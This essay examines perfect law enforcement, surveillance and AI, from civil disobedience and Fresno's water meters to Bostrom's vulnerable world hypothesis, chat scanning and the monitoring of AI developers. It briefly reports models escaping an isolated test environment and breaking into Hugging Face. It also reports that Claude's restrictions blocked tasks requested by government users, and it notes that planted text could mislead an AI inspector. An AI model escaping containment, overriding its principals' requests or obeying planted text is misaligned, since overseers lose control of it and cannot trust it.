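Detection alone would not end civil disobedience, though Kolt fears that AI enforcement could. Martin Luther King wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly" and accept the penalty. A protester who follows this advice wants the authorities to see her. If she sits down in the invented town's main street at noon, a camera adds little to what the police already know.

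**Technical prevention** would stop people from protesting a law by breaking it, because they would be unable to break it. Calo (2010), in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, imagines a Rosa Parks who never gets to the front of the bus and a Henry David Thoreau whose tax comes straight out of his pay. Thoreau spent a night in jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax to a government that allowed slavery. If the tax had been deducted automatically, he could not have refused.

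**Early arrest** would stop her too. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a 2016 essay that the law professor Richard Re wrote as a speech from 2031, describes legislators creating "warning sign" crimes, minor offenses that people tend to commit before serious ones. A machine that detects these offenses lets the police step in sooner. Britain has tried something similar without machine detection. In May 2023, three days after a new law on protest equipment took effect, London police arrested six anti-monarchy campaigners on the morning of King Charles's coronation. The police suspected that the campaigners planned to lock themselves to something with straps found in their van. The campaigners said the straps were for their placards, and the police released them without charge after the ceremony.

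Even open protests depend on private planning. In 1956 Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the leading civil rights organization. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the NAACP could keep the list private, because members whose names had come out had lost jobs and received threats. A state that records everyone's messages and movements could identify the members without asking for a list.

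Officials can also enforce the law in ways that attract little attention. When King joined protests in Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and 1962, the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had his officers arrest demonstrators politely and sent them to jails in neighboring counties so that his own never filled up. King chose 45 days in jail over a $178 fine, but someone paid the fine anonymously and officials made him leave after two days. The campaign won few concessions. Automated fines would attract even less attention, because tickets sent by post involve no arrests for newspapers to photograph.

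King's advice also assumes a penalty that a person can accept. A protester might spend a night in jail for a sit-in. But if officials then open her file and charge her with everything else they find there, she faces punishment for a year of her conduct. Full detection threatens civil disobedience mainly by letting officials increase the punishment after they have seen who took part.

### Grant's argument

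In his first inaugural address, in March 1869, President Ulysses Grant promised to enforce every law, whether or not he liked it. He said the most effective way he knew to get bad laws repealed was "their stringent execution".

Another reader of Schneier's post explained why this might work. People who can break a law freely already have most of the benefits of repeal, so they have little reason to campaign for it. Legislators may find this convenient. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, calls strict laws with lax enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", since activists get the law they want and the more numerous moderate voters get to ignore it. In *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths, the lawyer Steven Foster sets out the modern form of Grant's argument before rejecting perfect enforcement for other reasons. If speed cameras on every corner fined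 drivers for going one mile per hour over the limit, Foster expects that drivers' complaints would lead their representatives to raise it.

Laws that nobody enforces seem to last. Many American prosecutors were already ignoring adultery laws in 1930, but adultery remained a crime in New York until November 2024. Custers notes that many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. He offers this as an example of law evolving, but it took decades. Danish prosecutors had brought no blasphemy case since 1971 when, in February 2017, they charged a man who had filmed himself burning a Quran. Parliament repealed the law that June.

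Lax enforcement can also keep a law out of court. Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives since 1879, but in 1961 the Supreme Court refused to rule on the ban because the state almost never prosecuted anyone. Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood league, then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. The police arrested her, a court fined her $100, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck the law down. Her case combines the two arguments, since the law fell because she broke it openly and the state enforced it.

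But strict enforcement has not always led to repeal. A third reader of Schneier's post observed that Southern states enforced their segregation laws very well for decades, and that few Black people dared to break them until the civil rights movement organized them to do it together. The laws stayed in place while the people who suffered under them could not vote.

Prohibition supports both sides. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first offense from six months to five years, and four years later the country repealed the ban on alcohol. Grant could have claimed the repeal as a success for strict enforcement. But Calo notes that a government commission had found that many people would not comply despite a historic effort to enforce the ban, so Americans also knew from experience what life with alcohol was like. And by 1933, during the Depression, the government badly wanted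 the tax on beer.

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, allows for either result. He thinks citizens who accept a broad law because they expect little enforcement may resist strongly if technology makes the conduct impossible. But they may also get used to the technology and comply without thinking, even with rules that hardly matter. For this reason he disagrees with Mulligan (2008), who argued in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* against confusing objections to a law with objections to the technology that enforces it. Rich lists "stifling discussion" of the underlying rules among the drawbacks of technical prevention. If a car cannot exceed 50, there are no fines to complain about and no drivers going at 57 to learn from, so neither Grant's argument nor Marlinspike's gives much reason to expect the limit to change.

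### Perfect detection in Fresno

Fresno, California, has unintentionally tested part of Grant's argument. Since the mid-1990s, the city has let households water their lawns on only three nights a week in summer. Five part-time "water cops" enforced the rule. In the summer of 2016, 68 per cent of households broke it at least once, and the city penalized 0.4 per cent of violations. Every single-family house already had a smart meter that sent a reading every fifteen minutes, but Fresno used the meters only for billing and finding leaks.

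Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, ran an experiment with the city from July to September 2018. They randomly assigned households to enforcement by either the water cops or automated meters. The meters could not distinguish a sprinkler from a shower, so the city treated any use above a set threshold during banned hours as watering. The threshold was 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour, depending on the household. The researchers also varied the fines. Under the standard schedule, a household got a warning for the first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and $100 for the third. Other households faced half or a quarter of those amounts.

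| | Water cops | Smart meters |
|---|---|---|
| Households fined | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Households breaking the rule in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Water use fell by about 3 per cent on average, and by about 6 per cent among households with the lowest threshold and full fines. Reducing the fines made little difference. Almost half of the households monitored by meters still broke the rule each month, although the city punished only one violation per household per month and the experiment lasted only one summer. This somewhat eases Marlinspike's concern, because it suggests that people go on breaking a rule under near-total detection if the penalty is small.

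The number of households calling the water department rose by 654 per cent, and the number calling to complain or dispute a penalty rose by 1,102 per cent. In early August the city stopped issuing penalties for twelve days to catch up on calls. Residents also called city council members, some of whom began to talk about "Big Brother".

These percentages are so large partly because few people had called before. The meters produced 1,747 extra calls from about 40,000 homes, or one for every 23 homes. Callers tended to be people with more influence. Rich and poor households cut their water use by similar proportions, but the wealthy and the heaviest users complained more. Many callers were confused rather than opposed to the rule, and ended by asking for help with their sprinkler timers. Some objected to the experiment itself, which randomly gave neighbors different limits.

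The city suspended fines the day after the experiment ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more hours of watering and raise the threshold to 400 gallons an hour. It also banned fines based on meter readings, and the water cops went back to work.

Fresno therefore partly supports Grant's claim. Strict enforcement led the council to relax the rule within a year, after more than two decades of lax enforcement. But the council also got rid of the detector in the same vote, so nobody can tell whether residents would have accepted the meters with a looser rule. Lower fines had not reduced complaints, which suggests that money was not the main problem. Fresno had also fought over water meters for years before the experiment, so a city whose residents resented them less might have kept them.

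The backlash also doesn't show that the watering rule was bad. California suffers from severe droughts, and Browne and colleagues say their experiment cannot settle whether such rules are the best way to save water. Heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the complaints. Strict enforcement puts pressure on any law, good or bad, that inconveniences influential people.

### When anger changes the law

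Voters tend to attack the detector rather than the law when they want other people to obey the law. In 2010 Houston's voters chose to remove the city's red-light cameras, but they didn't try to legalize running red lights, because drivers want each other to stop. Voters are more likely to demand repeal if they see no point in the law even for their neighbors, as with the contraception ban. Their success also depends on who made the rule. A city council facing angry drivers can take down its cameras that week, but it may have to ask the state legislature to change the speed limit.

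The people who bear the penalties often cannot do either. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to return people who had escaped from slavery. In 1854 soldiers marched one of them, Anthony Burns, through Boston to a ship while tens of thousands of people watched. The sight turned many moderate citizens into abolitionists, and Massachusetts soon passed a law to obstruct further returns. Grant would have predicted this reaction, but it came from voters who had seen the enforcement and were in no danger from it themselves. Congress did not repeal the act until 1864, during the Civil War.

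A 1986 law set the same minimum sentence for five grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder. Courts applied it strictly for 24 years, mostly to Black defendants, before Congress reduced the ratio from 100:1 to 18:1. Enforcement can even take the vote away from people who would support repeal, since about four million Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction. Suppose 5.2 million of the invented country's ten million adults want to legalize a drug and 4.8 million do not. If 600,000 of the supporters use the drug and lose their vote when convicted, perfect enforcement means legalization loses by 4.6 million votes to 4.8 million.

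Re's imaginary speaker had expected perfect surveillance to lead to more lenient laws, and explains why it did not. The system published offenders' names, which made them ineffective lobbyists. Rich and well-connected offenders asked prosecutors for mercy instead of asking legislators for reform. As crime fell, the state had the resources to punish a larger share of the remaining offenders, and the movement to relax the drug laws faded. This story is fiction and proves nothing about what would happen, but it shows a gap in Grant's argument. The argument depends on people staying angry long enough to change the law, but if enforcement works, there will be fewer offenders each year with a reason to complain.

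### Counting the crimes

Governments can also cut back their criminal codes without waiting for a backlash. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on crimes created by federal regulations, which fill more than 175,000 pages. According to the order, probably nobody knows how many crimes they contain, not even the Justice Department. The order gave agencies a year to list the regulatory crimes they can enforce, along with the penalties for each and the state of mind it requires. It also discouraged criminal charges against people who had no reason to know they were breaking a rule, and told agencies to publish their criteria for referring cases to prosecutors. Many agencies published theirs that summer.

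A complete list would help legislators who wanted a code more like Core City's, since they cannot repeal crimes they don't know about. The designer of a detection system could also use it to determine what to look for. The order calls for restraint by officials but repeals nothing, and another president could reverse it in a day. Where a statute creates the penalty, Congress would have to act to make the change permanent, and as Stuntz explained, legislators seldom gain votes by making such changes. The order also exempts immigration law, so it does not help people who face deportation and cannot vote.

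One early case turned out much as Re had imagined. In September 2024 the runner Michelino Sunseri set a record on the Grand Teton, a mountain in Wyoming, and took a closed shortcut on the way down. He posted his route online, so detecting the offense took no effort. The National Park Service withdrew its support for criminal charges after the executive order, but prosecutors took him to trial anyway, and a judge convicted him in September 2025. Trump pardoned him two months later, but the ban on shortcuts stayed in place.

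## Should everyone be monitored to prevent catastrophe?

The case for near-total detection should be strongest for crimes like mass murder. Few people would object if the police caught everyone who planned a mass murder. The invented town's council learned something about its speed limit from the drivers who did 57 on the wide road, but nobody has to break the law against mass murder to test it.

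The best-known version of the argument for monitoring everyone comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far they have been white (helpful) or some shade of gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided one mostly by luck. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

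### The hypothesis and its premises

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

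1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something highly illegal.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
3. People have many different motives, and a few would help destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

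He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

Ordinary policing fails in this scenario because it works mainly by deterrence, and some people don't care whether they get caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them made one attempt to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of the attempts, 80 cities would still be destroyed. To have an even chance of losing no cities, the police would have to stop about 99.991 per cent of the attempts.

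Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects, and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if a tag cost about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output.

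The cheerful names hint that he sees the danger. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority leave dissenters with nowhere to hide. A government might build the system and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone else could put it to full use. As a partial remedy, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate.

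### Replies to Bostrom

People often read Bostrom's paper as a call for mass surveillance. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general defense against black balls would require. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends him similarly, noting that he calls continuous surveillance necessary in the case of a biological weapon so powerful that one misuse could kill billions. This is a fair reading, though Bostrom also says that the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen surveillance, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

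Other critics dispute the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technology will keep developing. The first point is true but may not help much, because one person with a powerful enough weapon could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with that aim would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new weapon would require.

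The second point is stronger, because a society can refuse to develop particular technologies without giving up research altogether. Bostrom partly agrees. He advises scientists not to work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium, for example, and to think twice before helping to develop machines that make DNA faster than they otherwise would be developed. But he doubts that such restraint would hold everywhere for long.

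Surveillance could also create some of the danger it is supposed to remove. A government that nobody can resist could devastate a civilization, and people who hate being watched might turn to violence. Bostrom answers that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but governments that already had surveillance systems have often added more in a panic.

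### Why leniency is worth less here

Most of the reasons for leaving violations unpunished hardly apply to someone planning mass murder. Legislators did not ban it expecting the police to overlook some cases. No council can set a fine equal to the harm. Aristotle's man with the iron ring broke the letter of the law without doing what it was meant to prevent, but it is hard to imagine anyone innocently destroying a city. One undetected bomber might also destroy a town that could tolerate a few hundred undetected speeding drivers.

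Thomas's complaint about oppression still holds, because it concerns the many people who are watched, who would gain nothing from leniency towards the guilty few.

Prevention also changes what the police look for. They have to act before the attack, when a plotter may have done nothing except buy laboratory equipment, read scientific papers or ask a chatbot about an earlier massacre. Almost everyone who does these things is harmless, so even a state that shows plotters no mercy would still need officials to judge carefully whether someone is a plotter.

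Suppose ten of a country's ten million adults are plotting a catastrophe. A detector that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. Bostrom predicts that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a detector that wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. A country can tolerate many more mistakes if officers respond to a flag with a polite phone call rather than an arrest.

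### From grave offenses to minor ones

A tag that could recognize bomb-making could also recognize someone rolling a joint. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. But he also expects the system to nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes, and the savings on police, courts and prisons to plausibly outweigh its cost. A finance minister who accepted that calculation would want the tags to enforce ordinary laws from the start.

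Surveillance powers associated with fighting terrorism have spread to ordinary matters. Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which confirmed that federal agents could search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, agents made about 11,000 requests for such warrants or for more time before telling the owner. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and more than 9,000 concerned drugs. In 2008, officials in the British town of Poole secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived close enough to a popular school. The officials relied on a surveillance law that newspapers described as an anti-terrorism measure, although its wording covered much more than terrorism. A tribunal ruled against the council, and Parliament later restricted councils' use of the power mainly to offenses that carry at least six months in prison.

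*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) links to a more recent example, reported by 404 Media, in which police used Flock cameras to track a man across state lines and create a pretext to search his car for cannabis. James Ball, who worked on the Snowden revelations for the *Guardian*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) spent billions of dollars on mass collection but could point to only one success, the discovery of an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. He blames this largely on the agency's inability to analyze so much data, which AI can now do. If he is right, the NSA's poor record is weak evidence that mass monitoring would still fail to find terrorists. AI would also make it worthwhile to search the data for offenses that analysts previously had no time to look for.

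Extending surveillance to lesser offenses is not always harmful. Denmark seems to have reduced crime by expanding its DNA database from a few very serious offenses to include burglary and simple assault. Parliament also chose that expansion openly, whereas families in Poole learned of their council's surveillance only after the council had followed one of them.

### How OpenAI scans conversations

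AI companies already monitor very large numbers of people for signs of serious violence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses software to flag worrying conversations. Staff review them and can close an account or report its owner to the police. Gizmodo reported that in 2025 the company went to the police only about people who posed an imminent threat to others.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old owner killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

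Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had considered referring the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the account's owner had opened a second account, which its system for recognizing banned users had missed.

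More detection would not have helped with the conversations on the first account, because the software detected them and a person read them eight months before the shooting. OpenAI was in the position of a prosecutor who knows of every violation and can choose which to pursue, except that OpenAI, a private company, had written the standard it applied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that it had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reports.

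Whether the company should have called the police is harder to judge without hindsight. Suppose 1,000 people describe shootings to a chatbot in similar terms, and one of them will carry one out. Reporting them all might save several lives, but it would also send the police to 999 people who were writing fiction, venting anger or feeling desperate. OpenAI has said it tries not to report people too readily, partly because an unexpected visit from the police can be distressing. Whether the benefit would justify those 999 visits depends on how the police treat the people they visit and whether they could recognize the one who is dangerous. The published accounts of the case give little basis for estimating either.

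OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting accounts. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them, and that experts in mental health and behavior help with hard cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. It began revising the criteria some months before the letter, but apparently did not review the accounts it had already banned under the old ones. O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags a conversation.

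OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The service has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one person in a million. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many reports the police took seriously, and how many attackers the company missed. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. Review may also be a bottleneck, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up.

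The company is also restricting what people can learn from ChatGPT. The chatbot will give fewer details about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI is working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, even when nothing in their conversations suggests violence. A historian of terrorism will run into the first restriction and a teenager writing a crime story into the second. Both are restricted because of the few people who might do something the company would report, though neither has done so.

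OpenAI reports far more people for child sexual exploitation. It sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals for the third quarter. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images they find. Possessing such an image is already a crime, so reviewers don't have to predict what someone will do.

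Even this narrow kind of detection makes mistakes. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler's groin to send to a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

### Screening orders for DNA

A more specialized system checks DNA orders for sequences that could be used to make biological weapons. Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from suppliers, which make them to match a sequence the laboratory sends. Most large suppliers compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an employee checks who the customer is and whether the laboratory has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or contact the authorities.

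This system covers only people who order DNA and does not need data on where anybody goes or what they talk about. It therefore has far fewer innocent people to flag. If 100,000 of the invented country's adults ordered DNA and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, instead of the 100,000 from monitoring everyone. Most of the wrongly flagged customers would lose a few days answering questions about their research.

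Screening can fail if a determined buyer finds just one careless supplier. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test the FBI knew about. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI protein-design tools could alter toxins so that screening software no longer recognized them. The software's makers then improved it, but it still missed about 3 per cent of the altered toxins most likely to work.

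Bostrom favored closing such gaps by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. This would burden some researchers and give those companies considerable market power, but it would not require monitoring the rest of the population.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US government fought over whether a supplier may refuse to help with general surveillance. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

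In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Citing a later court opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

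The department argues that the government, not a contractor, should decide how to use a lawful tool. The court opinion gives this position some practical support. Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

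Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit on surveillance because the law permits so much of it. Ball describes how federal agencies can legally buy bulk data about Americans and use it to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. If AI can combine those purchases into a record of nearly everyone's life, a promise to obey the law may not prevent near-total detection.

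Nobody elected Anthropic, and a contract is a poor way to decide how closely a state may watch its citizens. A company can also change its terms, and the government can buy from a competitor with fewer objections. But if Congress has not decided the question, the officials who want the tool will decide it themselves, and a supplier's refusal may be their only obstacle for a while.

Courts have split, partly because the government relied on two separate legal powers. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider measures against Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order leaves the department free to drop Claude, but not to punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the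 other designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the claim of a security risk, and held that the department had acted over a contract term rather than to punish Anthropic for its views on AI regulation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. None of these rulings decides whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

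### A narrow detector or a general one

The systems differ mainly in how much they can see.

| | DNA-order screening | Scanning chats for violence | Bostrom's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Those who order synthetic DNA | Everyone who uses the chatbot | Everyone |
| What triggers a flag | A match with a dangerous sequence | Words that suggest a planned attack | Any suspicious activity |
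| Usual cost of a false alarm | Questions and a delay | A stranger reads the chat; perhaps a ban or a police visit | Questions from an officer; perhaps a police visit or an arrest |
| Lesser rules it could enforce | Very few | Any offense that people mention | Nearly all |

The last row matters most for the rule of law. A supplier's record of DNA orders contains nothing about speeding, cannabis or attendance at a protest, so a future government could not use it to enforce rules against them or to find something to charge its critics with. The government could use a record of everyone's conversations for both purposes, even if the company that holds it searches only for killers today. Limiting what a detector collects is a more reliable way to keep it narrow than having officials promise not to look at the rest.

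The argument for general surveillance is that narrow systems protect only against dangers someone has foreseen. DNA screening, for example, would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass and batteries. Bostrom adds that a government might have only days after learning of such a weapon to stop people from using it, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build. If the weapon existed and its ingredients were in every home, he would probably be right that only general surveillance would be enough.

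But the general system would also have to cover nearly every country. If a tenth of the world's people lived in states that refused to join, about 800 of the 8,000 potential attackers would remain unwatched. Bostrom accepts this, and thinks strong global governance might have to compel such states to join. A country that adopted the tags without other countries would immediately give up its citizens' privacy for partial protection against a weapon that may never exist. Tighter DNA screening also works better if other countries adopt it, but a country that adopts it first gives up far less.

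## Should AI developers be monitored for every violation?

A government that fears a catastrophe caused by AI could monitor the companies that build the most capable models instead of monitoring the public. If near-total detection is acceptable for anyone, it should be acceptable for these companies, because there are perhaps a dozen of them, they keep detailed records, and they can afford good lawyers.

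### What regulators could watch

Training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach that total. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of this size to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports contain almost nothing about anyone's private life. But the threshold becomes less useful as better algorithms let companies build equally capable models with less computing.

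A company could also train a model without reporting it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to confirm their location, but that would not show what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that developers keep a record of each declared training run. Inspectors would then check whether the record accounted for the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for an undeclared run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

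Chips cannot show whether a company skipped its own safety tests, so regulators may want inspectors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies in September 2026 to consider "embedded auditors" for AI (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A state bill called the Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

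Inspectors who spend years in a company may come to share its views or hope to work there. The pool of experts is small. One person who contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, has since joined Anthropic. Another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the state agency that receives incident reports.

Employees may notice violations that inspectors miss. California's AI law protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the coverage. An engineer on another team who discovered a hidden violation would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

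AI could also do the inspecting. There is a precedent from the late 1990s, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments to check that sealed containers held weapons plutonium. The exact measurements were secret, so the instruments showed only a green or a red light. An AI inspector could treat a company's emails and test logs in the same way:

1. The company and the regulator agree on a question, such as whether the company released a model before finishing the tests it had promised.
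2. They load an AI model they both accept onto a sealed computer that can prove which software it is running.
3. The model reads the records and releases only a yes or a no.
4. The computer erases everything else.

In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype of a simpler system. It ran safety tests on a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer.

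This would be a filtered dragnet for companies. It could still leak secrets, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one document in a million, so the law would have to limit the number of questions. The inspector also could not read files the company withheld, and someone could plant text in a file to mislead it. A bare "yes" would give the accused company no reasons to rebut. One solution would be to give only the company the inspector's full reasoning, which it could produce in court if it contested the finding.

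### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law passed in Illinois. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act |
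|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
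| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The two American laws let companies write most of their own safety rules. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design the safeguards but asks for evidence that they work. That evidence can also inform stricter laws later.

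Under these laws, even perfect detection of violations would miss a lot of dangerous conduct because it is not a violation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the breach, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that omission a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Similarly, New York's law treats the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

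New York is still building the offices that will apply the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the law gives private citizens no right to sue, so James will decide which violations to pursue.

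The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Which reasons for leniency apply to a company?

Scarcity matters much less when regulators are watching a dozen companies instead of ten million people. A false positive also does less damage, since an official can call the company's lawyers and spend a week reviewing the file.

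Privacy is also a weaker objection to monitoring companies than to monitoring individuals. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that companies do not have the same right to privacy as individuals, and that an agency may investigate a company just to check that it is obeying the law. But an AI developer's servers also hold its employees' messages and its users' conversations, so a detector that read everything on those servers would also be monitoring members of the public.

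Mercy has only a small role in monitoring AI developers. A company has no equivalent of the parent who speeds to get an injured child to hospital, though its engineers might miss New York's 72-hour reporting deadline because they were still containing the incident. A regulator that oversees a dozen companies can hear every such excuse, so it can be fair without overlooking violations.

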